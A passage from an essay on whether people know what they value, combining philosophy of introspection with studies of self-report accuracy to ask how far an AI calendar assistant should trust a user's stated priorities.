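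Inner sense accounts fit this reply. They liken introspection to perception and propose that the mind contains a mechanism that takes mental states as input and produces representations of them. David Armstrong (not the Armstrong who wrote about inferring preferences) called this a self-scanning process. The connection between a state and its representation is causal, so it can fail, and in principle one person's scanner could be sensitive to another person's mind. Ana's report would then come from a scanner that only she happens to have, and evidence that the scanner was faulty would defeat the report. The scanner could detect a value only if there were a single stored state for it to copy, and there may be no such state if Ana's ranking consists of countless dispositions.

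Sydney Shoemaker objected that if introspection worked by inner sense, a perfectly rational person could be "self-blind", unable to tell what she believes or whether she is in pain. He thought this impossible. In his view, part of what it is for a rational person to believe something, or to be in pain, is to believe that she is in that state. Amy Kind replied that even if rational people must be capable of self-awareness, they might still achieve it by inner sense. Shoemaker's objection is much weaker for values than for pain, because it is easy to find rational people who can't tell whether their family or their career matters more to them.

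### Looking outward

Gareth Evans observed that when someone asks a person whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she doesn't examine her mind. She thinks about the state of the world. Philosophers call this the transparency method, and Byrne puts it as a rule:

*If p, believe that you believe that p.*

Jim follows this rule when he reasons from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining". He can reason only from a premise that he believes, so his conclusion is true when he reaches it, even if the rain stopped an hour ago. Byrne calls such a rule strongly self-verifying. It is reliable even though it looks like a terrible inference, since rain is no sign that anyone believes it is raining. The rule accounts for privileged access because Jim cannot easily go wrong by following it. It accounts for peculiar access because it works only on himself, and applying it to his officemate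 Pam would leave him with false beliefs about her.

Several philosophers doubt that anything similar works for desires. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued that there is no plausible way to recast "What do you want to do?" as a question about the world, and David Finkelstein made the same complaint. Byrne thinks they gave up too soon. When a companion asks whether he wants to eat Indian food or sushi, he thinks about the food, the décor and the trip across town. His first attempt at a rule is "If φing is the best option, believe that you want to φ", where φ stands for any action. This rule misses some desires, because he may also want sushi even though the Indian restaurant is better. It also invents some, because he may dislike both and go only to avoid offending a companion who might publish his poetry. He therefore revises it:

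*If φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ.*

Even the revised rule can lead to a false conclusion. Byrne imagines lying miserably on a sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would be lovely but not wanting to go. He calls the rule "practically" self-verifying, because people mostly want what they find desirable. He also explains why someone in this position doesn't apply the rule. A person will not conclude that she wants something if she believes she intends to do something else instead, and that this alternative is neither desirable nor better overall.

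Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, thinks people's desires differ from their judgements of what is good too often for those judgements to reveal what they want. A commuter can decide it would be good to cycle to work and still want to drive. Webber allows that a person can learn what she wants by asking what attracts her. But to answer that, she has to consult desires she already has, so she must know those in some other way. The method is fallible even when the question is only what would taste good. In Marcus's *Knowing what you Want*, a hungry diner reads the menu to find out what she wants and may later regret her choice.

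The method may work better for values than for wants. If values are desirable end states that guide conduct, then Ana's valuing time with her family more than a promotion is largely a matter of judging it more worth having. If she answers by thinking about families and careers, she is unlikely to be wrong about that judgement. But the method does not show whether the judgement guides her conduct. Ana could be like the man on the sofa, sure that evenings at home are worth more but unmoved by the thought. Signs that her judgements no longer moved her, as might happen in depression, would be a defeater. She may also end up making a moral claim instead of reporting her own values.

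### When asking creates the answer

Nishi Shah and David Velleman pointed out that the transparency method may not reveal what a person believed before the question came up. Someone who thinks about geopolitics to say whether she expects a third world war may form a belief on the spot or change one she already had. Telling her not to draw new conclusions won't help, because to comply she would have to know which conclusions she had already drawn.

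Falvey accepts that on a new topic, a person determines what he thinks by making up his mind. When a friend asks him what the weather is going to do, he looks at the sky and says, "I think it's going to rain." For older beliefs, Falvey argues, the person remembers his earlier conclusion and its grounds, then endorses them again or withdraws them. Defenders of transparency add that a person who has just formed a belief can still know that she has it. That is a fair reply if the question is what she thinks now, but not if it is what she thought this morning.

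Suppose the calendar program's first screen asks Ana to rank her family and her career, which she has never compared before. After some thought, she puts her family first. Her answer may be sincere, and true from that moment, without being evidence of what she valued last month. Her late hours last month would then not count against the report, because she had no such ranking at the time. For the same reason, the program could not infer that some constraint must have made her work late. Whoever wrote the question has also influenced her ranking. If the screen had asked about her ambitions first, she might have formed the opposite ranking just as sincerely.

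A value also takes longer to create than a belief about the weather. To believe that it will rain, Falvey only has to conclude that it will and keep that view for a while. A question on a settings screen can prompt Ana to judge that her family matters more than her career, and perhaps to resolve to act accordingly. But thinking about the question can't ensure that this judgment will guide what she does. Whether she has acquired a value depends on whether she carries out her resolution.

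### Making the report true

Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people ordinarily know their attitudes by making up their minds, so he sees no defect in forming an attitude while reporting it. A woman who wonders whether she is afraid of unemployment asks whether unemployment is something to fear, and the reasons she finds settle what she feels. Moran thinks people are entitled to answer this way because nobody could reason without assuming that their attitudes respond to their reasons. If a therapist convinced the woman that she wanted revenge, but she saw no reason for it, she might know she had the desire but would be estranged from it. Moran says the authority to make up one's mind differs in kind from the authority of someone with a good view of the facts.

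Moran's account fits values better than it fits many desires. He sets aside bodily appetites such as hunger, and Webber quotes him as admitting that a person can want something precisely because it is disgusting and still acknowledge the desire as her own. Such cases are harder to find among values, because people rarely value things they think worthless, even though they may crave them.

Lawlor (2003), in *Elusive reasons*, discusses psychological studies suggesting that people can author their attitudes and still lack authority when they report them. She concludes that reports are authoritative partly because they reliably express the attitudes that govern a person's further choices and behaviour. If Ana sincerely forms a ranking on Monday but never acts on it, the ranking would fail this test, however carefully she thought about it.

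Victoria McGeer explains how a report can come to govern later choices. Someone who tells her friends that she wants to go to the beach gives them a way to predict what she will do, and this obliges her to go when she gets the chance or tell them she has changed her mind. McGeer thinks people can predict their own behaviour extremely well because they can make their predictions come true. Akeel Bilgrami adds that a person's commitment is real only if she is prepared to criticise herself when she fails to live up to it, and to try to do better. The weak-willed Ana, who gives in to the nearest demand at six o'clock and reproaches herself on the train, passes this test, but she would fail it if she worked late purely for her career and never minded.

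Agency accounts have trouble explaining how this authority amounts to knowledge. Ana knows what she values only if her belief depends on what she values, and agency theorists in effect point out that she can change what she values. Because she can put her family first from tomorrow, her report that her family comes first is likely to come true, but that doesn't show it is true today. Her report may still be good enough for a program that has to plan her evenings, because those evenings are in the future.

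### What listeners have to assume

Other philosophers start with the listener. Donald Davidson, in "First Person Authority" (1984), argued that a listener cannot interpret a speaker without presuming that the speaker knows what she means. As Barz reconstructs the argument, people do communicate, and they could not without this presumption. Knowing what her words mean amounts to knowing what she thinks, so the listener must also presume that she knows what she thinks. Davidson accepts that a speaker can be wrong about the meaning of her own words, but the listener always has to rely on a difficult inference to understand her, and she does not.

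Davidson's argument is a good reason to take Ana's word about what she means by "above my career" and about what she believes. But it doesn't give her authority about whether she does value her family above her career. If Ana is mistaken about that, she still believes that her family comes first, knows that she believes it, and understands the words she uses to say so.

Expressivists compare statements about one's own mind with winces and smiles. Wittgenstein suggested that a person who says "I'm in pain" does so in place of crying out. Some of his followers concluded that such statements are neither true nor false, but Falvey shows with an example that this cannot be right. Someone can argue, "I love you, and Sheila loves you, and Sheila and I are your only friends, so all your friends love you." The argument is valid, so "I love you" must be capable of being true. Dorit Bar-On avoids this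 problem in *Speaking My Mind* (2004). She holds that "I'm so happy!" is true or false, but that the speaker says it directly from her happiness and not from evidence about how she feels. This is why it would normally be out of place to ask her whether she is sure that what she feels is happiness. In *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves* (2021), Winokur defends this approach and concludes that speakers have authority because they display their states of mind, whether or not they also know them.

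Ana might display what she values if her son ran in and she said, without thinking, that she would drop anything for him. It is less clear what she displays when she ranks two large parts of her life on a settings screen. One objection Winokur discusses is that expressivism leaves statements about dispositional states without authority. An expressivist could answer that Ana's words come as directly from her lasting concern for her family as a smile comes from pleasure. But evidence that she had rehearsed them, or had worked them out by studying her own conduct, would undermine that answer.

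Falvey's own account, which is mainly about belief, has a similar limit. A person who says "I believe the library is two blocks down" gives a cautious answer about the library and also ascribes a belief to herself. If she is sincere, she has the belief, so what she says about herself is true. Falvey holds that a listener may accept such statements unless there is reason to think that the speaker is insincere or has reached her answer by introspection. A patient in psychoanalysis who searches her memories to discover what she really believes about her father is studying herself much as an observer would, and her report has no special authority. If the same holds for values, Ana's offhand answer deserves more deference than one she reaches after a month of honest self-examination, which is an odd result for a listener who cares about accuracy.

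Crispin Wright discusses a more deflationary view, which some attribute to Wittgenstein, that people's authority about their own minds is a rule of social practice. Someone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "No, you don't" has failed to understand how such conversations work, just as someone who moves a rook diagonally has failed to understand chess. The rule doesn't depend on speakers having any special insight. It applies wherever people treat it as applying, and they may not apply it much to deep values. Ana's husband would break no rule of conversation by saying, "You say that, but you're never home." Byrne thinks that even Jim's authority about tea has little to do with convention, because Jim would lose it if he kept letting the tea go cold.

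### Katherine and the sceptics

Other philosophers think people know their own attitudes largely by interpreting themselves. Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that a person's knowledge of herself differs from her knowledge of others at most in degree, mainly because she is always there to observe what she does. She can also overhear her own silent monologue. Peter Carruthers proposes that a single "mindreading" system, which evolved for understanding other people, also interprets a person's own sensations and inner speech. Quassim Cassam also thinks that knowing one's beliefs and desires takes interpretation, and points out that even knowing about a pain sometimes takes effort.

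Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, gives the most detailed picture of how this might work. In Lawlor's example, Katherine is watching her young son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She can't tell whether they are a decision, a question or a stray thought. Over the following weeks, she notices that she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms as she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, and that she feels something like envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant. She tries out the sentence "I think I want another" to see whether it settles her mind, and she keeps the baby clothes. She may also notice that the child she imagines is always exactly like her son, and conclude that what she really wants is to have him all over again.

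Lawlor describes this as an inference to the best explanation. Katherine asks what keeps causing these thoughts and accepts the desire that would explain them. If she is right, she usually stops asking whether she wants a second child and begins to wonder how to manage one. But there is no conclusive sign that she is right. Some people find not knowing so uncomfortable that they seize on the first answer and try to live by it. Lawlor does not claim that people learn all their desires this way, since nobody needs to investigate whether they want to be over the flu. *Knowing Beliefs, Seeking Causes* (Lawlor 2008) makes a similar case for some beliefs.

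Lawlor uses Katherine's case to argue against Moran and Shoemaker. Moran would have Katherine ask whether a second child is worth wanting, but she can set that question aside and still wonder whether she wants one. She might decide that she does want one but that having one would still be a mistake. Shoemaker suggests that a rational person who wants something will say yes when someone offers it. If someone could offer Katherine another child, she would not know what to say without consulting her memories and imaginings again.

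Ana's question about her family and career resembles Katherine's but covers more of her life. If the sceptics are right, Ana has an advantage over any listener because she has felt the pang of each missed evening and they have not. She may also be a biased judge of that evidence. Experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people misidentified what had influenced their choices, give some reason to think so. Her authority would be that of a well-placed witness, and another person's evidence could outweigh it, although Alvin Goldman has explained why it is hard to calibrate introspection against anything else. On this view, an early answer also deserves less weight. If a program had asked Katherine on the night of the crib whether she wanted a bigger family, her answer would have been a guess.

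### Believing Ana or letting her decide

| Account | Does it reach values? | How can a sincere report be wrong? | Does outside checking make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance | No, mainly sensations | She misclassifies a feeling | Rarely |
| Inner sense | Only if there is a stored state to detect | The mechanism misfires | Yes, as with any instrument |
| Transparency | Yes, as judgements of worth | The judgement doesn't move her | Yes, on whether it moves her |
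| Davidson | Only what she means and believes | Her belief about herself is false | Yes, on whether that belief is true |
| Agency | Yes, as commitments | She doesn't keep to it | Yes, on whether she keeps to it |
| Expressivism | Doubtful unless spontaneous | Her words don't come from the value | Only given a reason for doubt |
| Social rule | As far as custom extends | In any way, since the rule guarantees nothing | Yes, though saying so may be rude |
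| Self-interpretation | Yes | She misreads her own evidence | Yes |

Some of these accounts give a listener a reason to believe Ana. If she has a working inner sense or interprets herself well, her report is evidence from the person best placed to know. Transparency gives the listener a reason to believe her about what she judges worth having, and expressivism gives a reason to believe what she says spontaneously. Davidson's argument gives a reason to believe only that she means what she says and thinks it true.

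The social rule and Moran's account both support treating Ana as the person who decides. The rule gives the listener no reason to think that she is right, and Moran's account gives little reason to think that she has detected a value she already had. A waiter can bring a customer the soup she ordered without judging whether she would have enjoyed the fish more. Similarly, the program can keep Ana's evenings free because she asked it to. On Lawlor's and McGeer's accounts, her decision is also evidence about how she will live if her reports tend to govern what she does later.

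The difference matters when Ana has not decided. Suppose a client asks for a meeting during her son's school holiday while she is on a flight, and the program has to reply before she lands. Her authority to decide can't settle the matter, because she hasn't said anything about it. The program has to work out what she would want, which requires a true belief about how much her family matters to her. Her authority is also weakest here, because the accounts that best support believing what she says about this, inner sense and self-interpretation, are the ones on which she can most easily be wrong.

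## How accurate are people's reports of what they value?

The program that has to answer Ana's client needs an estimate of how often people are right about themselves, and none of the accounts of first-person authority provides one. Psychologists and economists have measured several such figures, but usually for homes, films and lotteries rather than families and careers.

Insincerity and error require different experiments. Researchers study sincerity by having people lie or tell the truth and testing whether others can tell which they are doing. They study competence by removing the motives for lying and comparing what people say about themselves with other evidence. The evidence available depends on the kind of report.

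| Kind of report | What Ana might say | What researchers could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A want | "I'd like to be home by six tonight" | What she chooses soon afterwards, or how she rates it |
| A priority | "In a job, short hours matter more to me than pay" | The weights that best fit many of her choices |
| A cause | "I stayed because of the presentation" | The effect of something the researchers varied |
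| An enduring value | "I value my family above my career" | Her conduct over years |

Researchers have tested reports of causes and priorities fairly often, and reports of wants occasionally. They have rarely tested reports of enduring values, which matter most for Ana's program.

### Honesty

Most people seem to lie rarely, and a few lie a great deal. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 adults how many lies they had told in the previous 24 hours. About 60 per cent said none, and about 5 per cent told half of all the reported lies. Some respondents may have lied in their answers, so the true number of lies could be higher. Many everyday lies are small and meant to avoid embarrassment or make a good impression.

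Listeners are poor at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 others. The judges did not know the speakers and had no training or equipment, and in a typical study half the statements were lies. They classified 54 per cent of statements correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies. Bond and DePaulo point out that an effect of this size is about average for social psychology, so people have some ability to detect lies, but too little to be much use in judging a single statement.

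Listeners may judge honesty poorly partly because of the signs they look for. Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers two explanations for the poor results, that listeners rely on the wrong signs and that there are few good signs to rely on. Bond and DePaulo also found that speakers look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed. In a later analysis by the same two researchers, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who did not. Listeners who judge by a person's manner will therefore often suspect honest people who are anxious about the outcome, as Ana might be if she were pleading for her evenings.

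Timothy Levine's truth-default theory offers a more favorable interpretation of these results. According to the theory, people ordinarily believe what others tell them and consider whether it is a lie only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie or a fact that doesn't fit. This habit serves them well because most statements are honest. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from this perspective and discusses the even split between lies and truths that deception experiments nearly always use.

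The split between honest and dishonest statements makes a large difference. Suppose that a share *h* of all statements is honest, and that judges still recognise 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies. The judges are right in 0.61*h* + 0.47(1 − *h*) of cases, and a listener who believes everybody is right in *h* of cases. In the laboratory, where *h* is 0.5, the judges are right 54 per cent of the time and the trusting listener 50 per cent. If nine statements in ten are honest, the judges are right about 60 per cent of the time and the trusting listener 90 per cent. The judges do better only when fewer than about 55 per cent of statements are honest. This comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because people who knew that lies were rare would make fewer accusations. It also treats a missed lie and a false accusation as equally bad, which they often aren't. Even so, it strongly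 supports presuming that Ana means what she says, a presumption Fricker was already willing to grant.

People can also distort their answers without quite lying, through social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. This bias is easiest to detect where answers can be checked against records. In *What the Polls Don't Show*, Hadaway, Marler and Chaves (1993) compared how many Americans told pollsters they went to church each week with estimates based on attendance counts. Actual attendance was about half of what people claimed. Some who overstated their attendance were presumably lying, but others may have thought of themselves as regular churchgoers and answered accordingly, so the bias can affect competence as well as sincerity.

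Both problems could affect Ana's answer that "family comes first." How serious they are probably depends on who can see it. If her manager can read her calendar settings, saying that work comes first may make her look better.

### Why people chose as they did

Experiments on people's competence at self-report mostly use topics that people have little reason to lie about, such as kitchens and stockings. The most famous are in Nisbett and Wilson's "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one, 52 shoppers in a discount store compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and about 12 per cent the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the experimenters suggested it. In another experiment, people watched a film while a power saw ran outside.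 Many said that the noise had lowered their opinion of the film, but people who watched without the noise rated it about the same.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. When asked for a reason, they give one that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. They are right when that reason happens to be the real one.

The experiments measured the effect of position or noise on a whole group, which is only a loose test of whether any one person's explanation was true. If position had made no difference, about 25 per cent of the shoppers would still have chosen the pair on the right. Position may therefore have swayed as few as 15 of every 40 who chose it, and the other 25 would have been correct to deny its influence, though the quality they thought they saw in the stockings was still not there. The shoppers were wrong about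 why they liked a pair, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they were wrong about which pair they liked. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson also conceded that he and Nisbett had been wrong about responses with conscious causes, because people do have privileged access to those causes.

Deliberate choices between options with several features are a good place to look for conscious causes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

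Morris and colleagues count as true the weights that best explain a person's choices. In the simplest model, the value of a home is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

where each *x* is how well the home does on an attribute and each *w* is the weight the person gives it. The model picks the weights under which the person's actual choices are most probable. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes in this way. Morris and colleagues found that only about 40 per cent of people did, so they also fitted models of common short cuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone.

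Reported and fitted weights agreed closely. For the average person, the correlation across the nine attributes was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in a second and 0.57 for films, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. About half the people in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to remember and report. Excluding everyone who had relied on a single attribute, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate in reporting which method they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported whether they had used each of three shortcuts, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

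These results might only show that people are competent observers of their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to a stranger and asked the stranger to work out the weights. The strangers were less accurate, with correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though only they were paid for accuracy. This is some evidence of peculiar access in Byrne's sense. People with more experience of choosing homes were no more accurate, which counts against the explanation that choosers did better because they remembered earlier house-hunting.

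Decision scientists expected a much lower correlation. When Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 of them, the average prediction was 0.44, and senior faculty predicted 0.32. But individual participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted who would be accurate. People who described themselves as introspective were no more accurate than others, so a listener learns little by asking Ana whether she knows herself well.

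The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. Morris's participants saw every attribute labelled, and the researchers had told them to notice how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were responding to something unlabelled that they would not have considered a reason. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to report when the options aren't presented in a table. If that is right, Ana may know well how she weighs a school play against a client meeting but not realize that she stays later when her colleague is still at his desk.

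### Answers that change without anyone noticing

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they are handed the opposite of what they chose, as they should if they know what they prefer. The researchers asked participants which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, on three of the 15 trials the experimenters used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants failed to notice 87 per cent of these swaps at the time. Some justified the choice with features that only the rejected face had. The effect is known as choice blindness.

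Other researchers have also used the method. *Magic on the Menu* describes a version in which supermarket shoppers tasted jam and tea, and mentions that the original effect is stronger when an experimenter turns over the cards in person than when they appear on a computer screen. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* applied the method to politics.

The version closest to Ana's case concerns moral attitudes. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated statements about issues then in the news, such as government surveillance of email. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their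 answers, a strip of paper had come away and exposed reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to read people's email now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

People failed to correct about half of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of their two. Many then argued fluently for the position they had rejected a few minutes earlier. They had not been indifferent, since the reversals that people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People with stronger opinions on an issue were more likely to notice, but 31 per cent of reversals went unnoticed even when the original answer was a 1 or a 9. Those who said that they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than others.

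Hall and colleagues judge accuracy against people's first answers, which are themselves self-reports. Their experiments can therefore show that people lose track of what they said, but not that it was wrong. Losing track of an answer does not obviously mean that a person doesn't hold the value. A person who reads her own mark on a form has good reason to think she made it, and the experimenter reinforced this by asking "so you do agree that …?" Most of the statements were also about what is right for everyone, which makes them closer to moral claims than to self-reports of values.

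If a value learner such as the calendar program shows Ana a summary of her priorities, her approval is much weaker evidence than it looks, even if she explains why the summary is right. She might have approved the opposite summary. Her first answer, given before anyone suggested one, is stronger evidence, and so is an extreme rating.

### What people say against what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. Many economists have dismissed stated preferences altogether. One way to compare the two is to test which better predicts a person's next choice.

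Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, asked 239 people to choose the best of three imaginary homes 14 times, and then to divide 100 per cent among six attributes according to how much each had influenced them. One or two days later, the same people did both tasks again with new homes. Weights fitted to the first day's choices predicted 83.6 per cent of the second day's choices. The weights people had stated on the first day predicted 81.5 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The stated weights did almost as well as the fitted ones even though they had not been adjusted to match any choices.

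The stated weights were also more stable from one day to the next, correlating at 0.76 on average, while the weights fitted to choices correlated at 0.47. Cash and Oppenheimer calculate that the second figure would have been 0.75 if people had applied their first day's preferences consistently, so most of the instability came from people's choices rather than from the statistical fitting.

Cash and Oppenheimer also found that stated and fitted weights correlated at about 0.54, much lower than Morris's figures for homes, but the two studies calculate different things. Morris and colleagues compare attributes within one person, so a person can score well partly by knowing that nearly everybody cares more about size than about some minor feature. Cash and Oppenheimer compare people on one attribute at a time, which is harder. Also, two unsteady measures can't correlate perfectly even when they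 measure the same thing. The usual formula puts the highest correlation to expect here at the square root of 0.76 × 0.47, or about 0.60. This is only a rough guide, since people stated their weights in the same sitting as they chose, but it suggests that much of the disagreement is noise in the choices.

Cash and Oppenheimer's participants only had to fill in numbers against a list, but people who use AI systems more often have to put things in their own words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well 267 American adults could do this for choices between lotteries. Each participant first made 13 choices. With those choices still in view, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, then decided whether the agent should work from the instructions or the 13 choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which Ellis and Huang count as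 their true preferences. Participants did not know that anyone would compare the agents' choices with their own, and their bonus could depend on what an agent chose, so they had good reason to write useful instructions.

An agent given a person's past choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of the new ones, and an agent given the instructions predicted 71 per cent. An agent that knows nothing about the person is a better baseline than chance (50 per cent), and it got 65 per cent right because most people choose alike on many lotteries. Compared with that baseline, the instructions added six percentage points and the past choices added nine. Two past choices from the harder questions were enough to match the instructions. Two from easy questions, where nearly everyone picks the same lottery, raised the score only to 68 per cent.

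Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to how people write their instructions. When the AI model wrote instructions for each person from that person's 13 choices, an agent using them predicted 73 per cent, about as well as an agent given the choices themselves, so text can carry the information. The AI-written instructions averaged 1,546 characters against 239 for the human ones, and referred more to expected value and less to the highest prize. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with a different company's model, the main results held, but the instructions that model wrote did no better than people's.

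Results varied a lot from person to person. Past choices worked better for 46 per cent of people, instructions for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the biggest advantage among people whose decisions broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Suppose a woman prefers a certain prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one. If both chances shrink to a quarter of what they were, to 25 and 20 per cent, under the theory she should still choose the smaller prize, but many people switch. Among people who never broke the rules in this way, the two agents did about equally well. With each violation, up to a maximum of four, the agent with instructions did 4.1 percentage points worse and the agent with choices 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences that are harder to put into words.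 They might also be making mistakes that they would disown, in which case it is doubtful whether predicting those mistakes should count as success.

People could not tell which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent chose the agent that turned out to be better, which is not reliably different from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, so the mistakes came from their expectations. A program therefore can't decide whether to go by Ana's words or her record just by asking her.

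Choices between lotteries are better evidence of what people value than choices at work. Ana may work late because her manager has threatened to dismiss her or because she needs to pay for her son's care, and in either case her hours would be misleading and her words true. Those pressures are absent when people choose between lotteries in a laboratory. Ellis and Huang themselves list temptation and social desirability as cases in which a person's true preference may be unclear. Their result is a good reason to let people show an AI system what they want when the examples are free of such influences, but a weak reason to trust Ana's timesheet over her word.

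When people's written instructions conflicted with their choices, the AI models also differed in which they followed. Given both, the model in the main experiment sided with the instructions in 67 per cent of these cases, and the other model did so in 49 per cent. People who let these systems decide for them are therefore also accepting a policy on how far to trust self-reports, and they may not have been told what it is.

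### General priorities and specific requests

Ana's statement is more general than anything in the lottery study. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), tests whether people's general priorities match what they reward in particular cases. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how important each of seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety, was to them in an AI model's answers. They then held about six conversations each. In every conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the person rated each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues treat these 29,347 ratings as what people really prefer.

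To compare people's stated priorities with their ratings, the researchers needed to measure qualities such as how factual or creative each answer was. They began with features a computer can count: numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative", and cautionary phrases for "safe". By this measure, people who rated a quality as more important than the others did not reliably give higher ratings to answers with more of the matching feature. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

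Chen and colleagues then measured the same qualities by how other participants had perceived each model. This time, people who cared relatively more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, with an average effect of 0.93 points. The effect vanished when they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality. The priorities had looked worthless at first mainly because the computer's features were poor measures of what people meant. For instance, the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to whether people found an answer factual.

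There are reasons for caution about this result. The perceptions are averages over many people, so they are steadier than any single measurement, and they describe models in general rather than the particular answer someone was rating. If people saw a model as strong on one quality, they mostly saw it as strong on all the others. When Chen and colleagues removed this overall impression of quality, the effect shrank to 0.29 points.

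The program could easily make the same mistake with Ana. If it measured "family first" by how many evenings she spends at home, it might find that her stated priority is unrelated to her conduct, even though her son might say that she has never missed a match.

Answer length, which the survey had not mentioned, had the strongest link to ratings. Longer answers scored 5.56 points higher for a typical difference in length. People's ranking of the seven qualities did not predict how much they personally rewarded length, but their specific requests did. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when Chen and colleagues looked only at requests from earlier conversations. The computer rules used to find these requests missed roughly four in five of them, so the relationship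 is based on the most explicit ones. Oddly, a request made in the same conversation as the ratings had no detectable link with them.

The reasons people gave for their choices also fit the above reading of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. A person who said she had chosen an answer because it was informative had usually also rated it as informative, but her reason had little to do with any feature the computer could count. People tended to find longer answers more informative, though, so her reason may have been true but incomplete, because length may have influenced how informative the answer seemed to her. People seem better at reporting how an option struck them than at identifying what caused that impression.

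None of this helped much in predicting an individual's next choice. A model given no information about the person ranked pairs of answers correctly 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding the person's stated priorities made no detectable improvement. Adding their specific feedback raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues cite two other projects with similar results. PRISM-X returned to 530 of the same people two years later and found that training a model on an individual's own preferences worked only slightly better than training it on pooled data. LiteraryTaste compared 60 readers' stated tastes with their choices between pairs of creative texts and found the stated tastes of limited use.

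Behaviour was no better as a guide to the individual. Chen and colleagues used half of a person's conversations to estimate how much she rewarded each feature, and this estimate correlated at only 0.02 with the one from the other half. For the reasons people gave, the correlation was between 0.55 and 0.76. As in Cash and Oppenheimer's study, what people said was much steadier than what their choices implied. Steady reports can still be inaccurate, since someone can give the same wrong account of herself every time. But a learner that has seen only a handful of Ana's choices should not assume that they are better evidence than her words.

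### Enduring values

None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether a ranking like Ana's guided their lives. Cash and Oppenheimer waited a day or two. They got similar results with imaginary jobs, colleges and romantic partners as with homes, but a person who picks a job from a table of attributes doesn't then have to do it. Hall's survey included a ranking as general as Ana's, of welfare above personal integrity, but it tested only whether people noticed a reversal within minutes.

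There is reason to expect people to report their enduring values less accurately than what they value in a home. Ana has no table listing what her family and her career each offer, and Morris and colleagues suggest that reports may be less accurate in social matters, where people may not want to know or admit what moves them. On the other hand, she has years of experience with both. In Hall's survey, politically active people noticed reversed statements about current issues more often than reversed principles, which may mean that people hold more firmly to opinions they act on. Nobody has measured the net effect of these considerations.

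Measuring how accurately people report their values requires judgment as well as records of their behavior. Researchers could ask several thousand people to rank their families and careers by importance, then record how they spent the next ten years. Some who ranked family first might work every evening, and the researchers would still have to decide which of them had been wrong about what they valued.

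## How can default trust be expressed in probabilities?

Nobody knows how often people are right about their enduring values, but the calendar program must still decide how much Ana's word should change its estimate of what she wants. Using probability theory, the program can state how much it trusts her before she has any record and calculate how quickly a record should change that trust.

### What one answer is worth

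Let V be the claim that Ana values her family above her career, and suppose the program asks her whether V is true. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a yes on the odds of V, meaning the probability that V is true divided by the probability that it is false:

*odds of V after the answer = odds of V before × P(yes | V) / P(yes | not V)*

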